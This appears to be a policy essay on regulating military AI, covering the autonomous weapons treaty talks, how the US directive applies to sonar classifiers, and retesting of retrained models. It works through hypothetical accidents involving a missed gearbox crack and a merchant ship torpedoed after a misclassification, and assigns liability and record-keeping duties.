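Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers mines and blinding lasers. By August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from an existing draft. The chair of a group of government experts told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

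The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without settling that question. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

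The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a binding treaty on humanitarian grounds. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it argues that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. That fairly describes a torpedo waiting on the seabed. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Most anti-submarine weapons would probably be restricted rather than banned, because they target a vessel.

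Another argument for a treaty is that it would be harder to change than the US directive. A president ordered the directive rewritten within 90 days, and a later president could do the same. A treaty would also bind navies that have no comparable policy.

The most serious objections are practical. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the largest submarine fleets. Verification would also be difficult, because two outwardly identical uncrewed submarines might differ only in a line of software that determines whether one needs human approval before it fires. Supporters can answer that states signed the Hague rule on torpedoes without a way to inspect each other's torpedoes, and that a legal limit influences what navies order and what their officers refuse to do. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a suggestion that states prepare to move the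 talks outside the consensus framework. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover sonar software. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty with that scope would not apply when a classifier labels a sonar contact and a person then fires.

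### Sonar software that only advises

Critics sometimes understate how far the US directive covers such software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets or point them out to operators. An MH-60R helicopter that carries both a torpedo and a classifier probably fits that definition. Its software would not need a senior review but would need realistic testing, a display that trained operators can understand, and further tests after changes.

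The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. It may therefore not cover a seabed sensor that labels a contact and sends the label to the same helicopter, even though the sensor might use the same model and an error might sink the same ship. The ordinary rules for buying equipment would still require some testing, but not the directive's standard of human judgement or its tests aimed at preventing unintended attacks.

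A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on defences against aerial drones follows similar reasoning. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memorandum does not apply to submarine hunting. A hydrophone that only picks up sound is harmless, but when software classifies that sound as a submarine, someone may act on the judgement.

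Some officials consider human approval enough. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for any AI tool, which helpfully makes it clear who decided. Sonar crews have long used imperfect aids, and long reviews could delay software that would keep them from attacking whales. Certification might also make crews less careful, since the West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser described as well tested.

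Making the operator responsible for errors does not eliminate automation bias. An operator who receives only a classification label from a seabed sensor still has nothing to check it against.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). His question covered targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An article on the legal website Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions without overhauling them.

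The CSIS proposal is hard to limit because a radar, a chart and a forecast of water temperature all contribute to an attack, and a senior review of each would overwhelm the reviewers. A workable test would be whether the crew can check the output against other evidence in the time available. A ship's radar usually passes this test because a lookout or a second radar can confirm what it shows, but a seabed sensor that sends only a label does not.

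Software that fails this test needs approval from a named person more than from three senior officials. The Army's maintenance credits are a good model. An engineering office could approve one version of a classifier for certain waters, sonobuoys and types of vessel, after seeing its error rates on encounters that were not in the training data. If a crew moved from the North Atlantic to the Persian Gulf, the approval would lapse and the software could go back to marking sounds for an operator to examine.

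### Retesting after a change

Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any change to a weapon's software after its first operational test, to ensure safety features still work. It also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. These requirements conflict when a crew retrains a classifier in minutes, as with SensorMAX, because a formal test of each update could take longer than the flight.

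A substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or environment also requires a new senior review. Several small updates could add up to a substantial change even if none is substantial on its own. Comparing each new version with the one officials approved, as well as with the previous version, would reveal the cumulative change.

Under the memorandum on drone defences, by contrast, the services will not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the official announcement. This rule works for a change such as a new mounting bracket, but nobody can tell whether a change to a learned model has created a new risk until they have tested it.

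Testers could approve a plan for updating the model in advance. They would specify which parts of the model may change, who may label new sounds, and which stored recordings every update must classify correctly before a crew uses it. An update outside the plan would need a full test before use. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices with software that learns.

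The plan still needs independent review, and the directive assigns much of that work to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which published the F-35's false alarm figures. The office sets standards for testing after changes and approves test plans for the largest programmes. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. Testing continued because the services' own test agencies run most of the trials, but DOT&E has about half as many people to question their results while software changes more often.

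Congress may also move some testing closer to the buyers. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority. Testers who work beside the crews would learn faster what goes wrong at sea. But they would also report to a commander whose job is to field the systems quickly, so DOT&E's separate reports to Congress are worth keeping.

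### A missed gearbox fault

Suppose the Army grants a credit that replaces a helicopter gearbox inspection with vibration monitoring. Mechanics complain about false alarms, and an engineer raises the alert threshold. Months later, the readings from a cracked gearbox stay just below the new threshold. The maintainer sees a clean record and signs, the pilot accepts the aircraft, and the gearbox fails in flight and kills two people.

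The maintainer and the pilot did what the rules required. They would bear more responsibility if the vibration data had failed to download and the maintainer had signed anyway. A commander who had pressed the unit to fly with a broken sensor would share the blame.

The most important questions are for whoever approved the credit and the new threshold. If the airworthiness office accepted a detection rate of 95% and the fleet develops 10 such cracks a year, it accepted missing about one every two years. That may have been a good decision if the old inspection missed more. If the engineer changed the threshold without repeating the calculation, nobody accepted the new miss rate.

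The vendor could be liable for a defect or for hiding known failures, but US law limits that liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain design claims. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not. A vendor that had seen its model miss similar cracks and said nothing could lose this protection. The victims' families generally could not sue the US government, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950) bars claims for injuries that arise from military service.

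An investigator would need the gearbox, the raw vibration readings, the software version and the threshold in force on that flight. They would also need the evidence behind the maintenance credit and a record of who changed the threshold and why. Without the old threshold, they could not tell whether the model had missed the crack or the engineer had changed the threshold to a level that kept the software from flagging it.

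### A merchant ship taken for a submarine

Suppose a helicopter crew protecting a convoy at night hears a propeller. A nearby merchant ship has switched off its AIS, and the helicopter has its radar off to avoid detection. A classifier that another crew retrained an hour earlier labels the sound as a submarine, with a score of 91%. The operator listens for 20 seconds and agrees. The commander approves an attack, and because the crew expects a shallow submarine, it removes the depth limit that would have kept the torpedo below surface ships. The torpedo hits the merchant ship and kills 20 sailors.

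The operator could be held responsible for ignoring a sign that the contact was on the surface, but perhaps not for trusting a plausible label. The commander's decisions are harder to defend, because the law of war requires reasonable precautions at sea and a short use of radar might have revealed the ship. Removing the depth limit took away the last protection that did not depend on the classifier. An honest mistake is not normally a war crime, since the offence of attacking civilians requires intent, but a court martial could still punish negligence.

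The crew that retrained the model may have caused the error with one wrong label, without knowing that another helicopter would use the model. If the navy allowed updates without checking them against stored recordings, the people who designed and approved the procedure are more at fault. The table lists what each party could be held responsible for in both cases.

| Party | Missed gearbox fault | Merchant ship |
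|---|---|---|
| Operator | Signing without the required data, or ignoring an alert | Ignoring contrary evidence, or labelling a sound carelessly |
| Commander | Pressing a unit to fly with faulty monitoring | Failing to take reasonable precautions before the attack |
| Testing or approving body | Accepting weak evidence for the credit or threshold | Approving the classifier or its updates without adequate tests |
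| Vendor | A defect, or known misses that it did not disclose | A defect, or known confusions between ships and submarines that it did not disclose |
| State | Care of its own personnel, within the limits of its law | Compensation if the attack broke international law |

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so it would owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if six people shared the fault. It might also pay without admitting liability. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States later paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families in a settlement, without admitting legal liability.

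That case also shows why recordings matter. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. Without those data, investigators might have blamed the radar for a human error.

After the attack on the merchant ship, investigators would need the sound recording, the model's scores, the torpedo's settings and the orders. They would also need a copy of the exact model that was running, the examples used in its last update and the name of the person who labelled them. The model may have changed again before the helicopter landed, so the system has to save each version automatically. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a similar record from teams that use AI to write or test software. They must list the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon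 CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

A cheap memory card can hold eight hours of recordings from 32 sonobuoys, which come to about 37 gigabytes if each sonobuoy takes 20,000 16-bit measurements a second. The recordings would include sounds that the software filtered out, so investigators could check whether it had dismissed a real submarine.

Records would be harder to obtain in the merchant ship case than after a gearbox failure, when the investigators usually work for the government that owns them. The ship might belong to a neutral country, and the navy would have reason to withhold recordings that reveal what its sonobuoys can hear. A judge or expert with security clearance, acceptable to both governments, could examine the recordings and report only whether the crew had evidence that the contact was a merchant ship.
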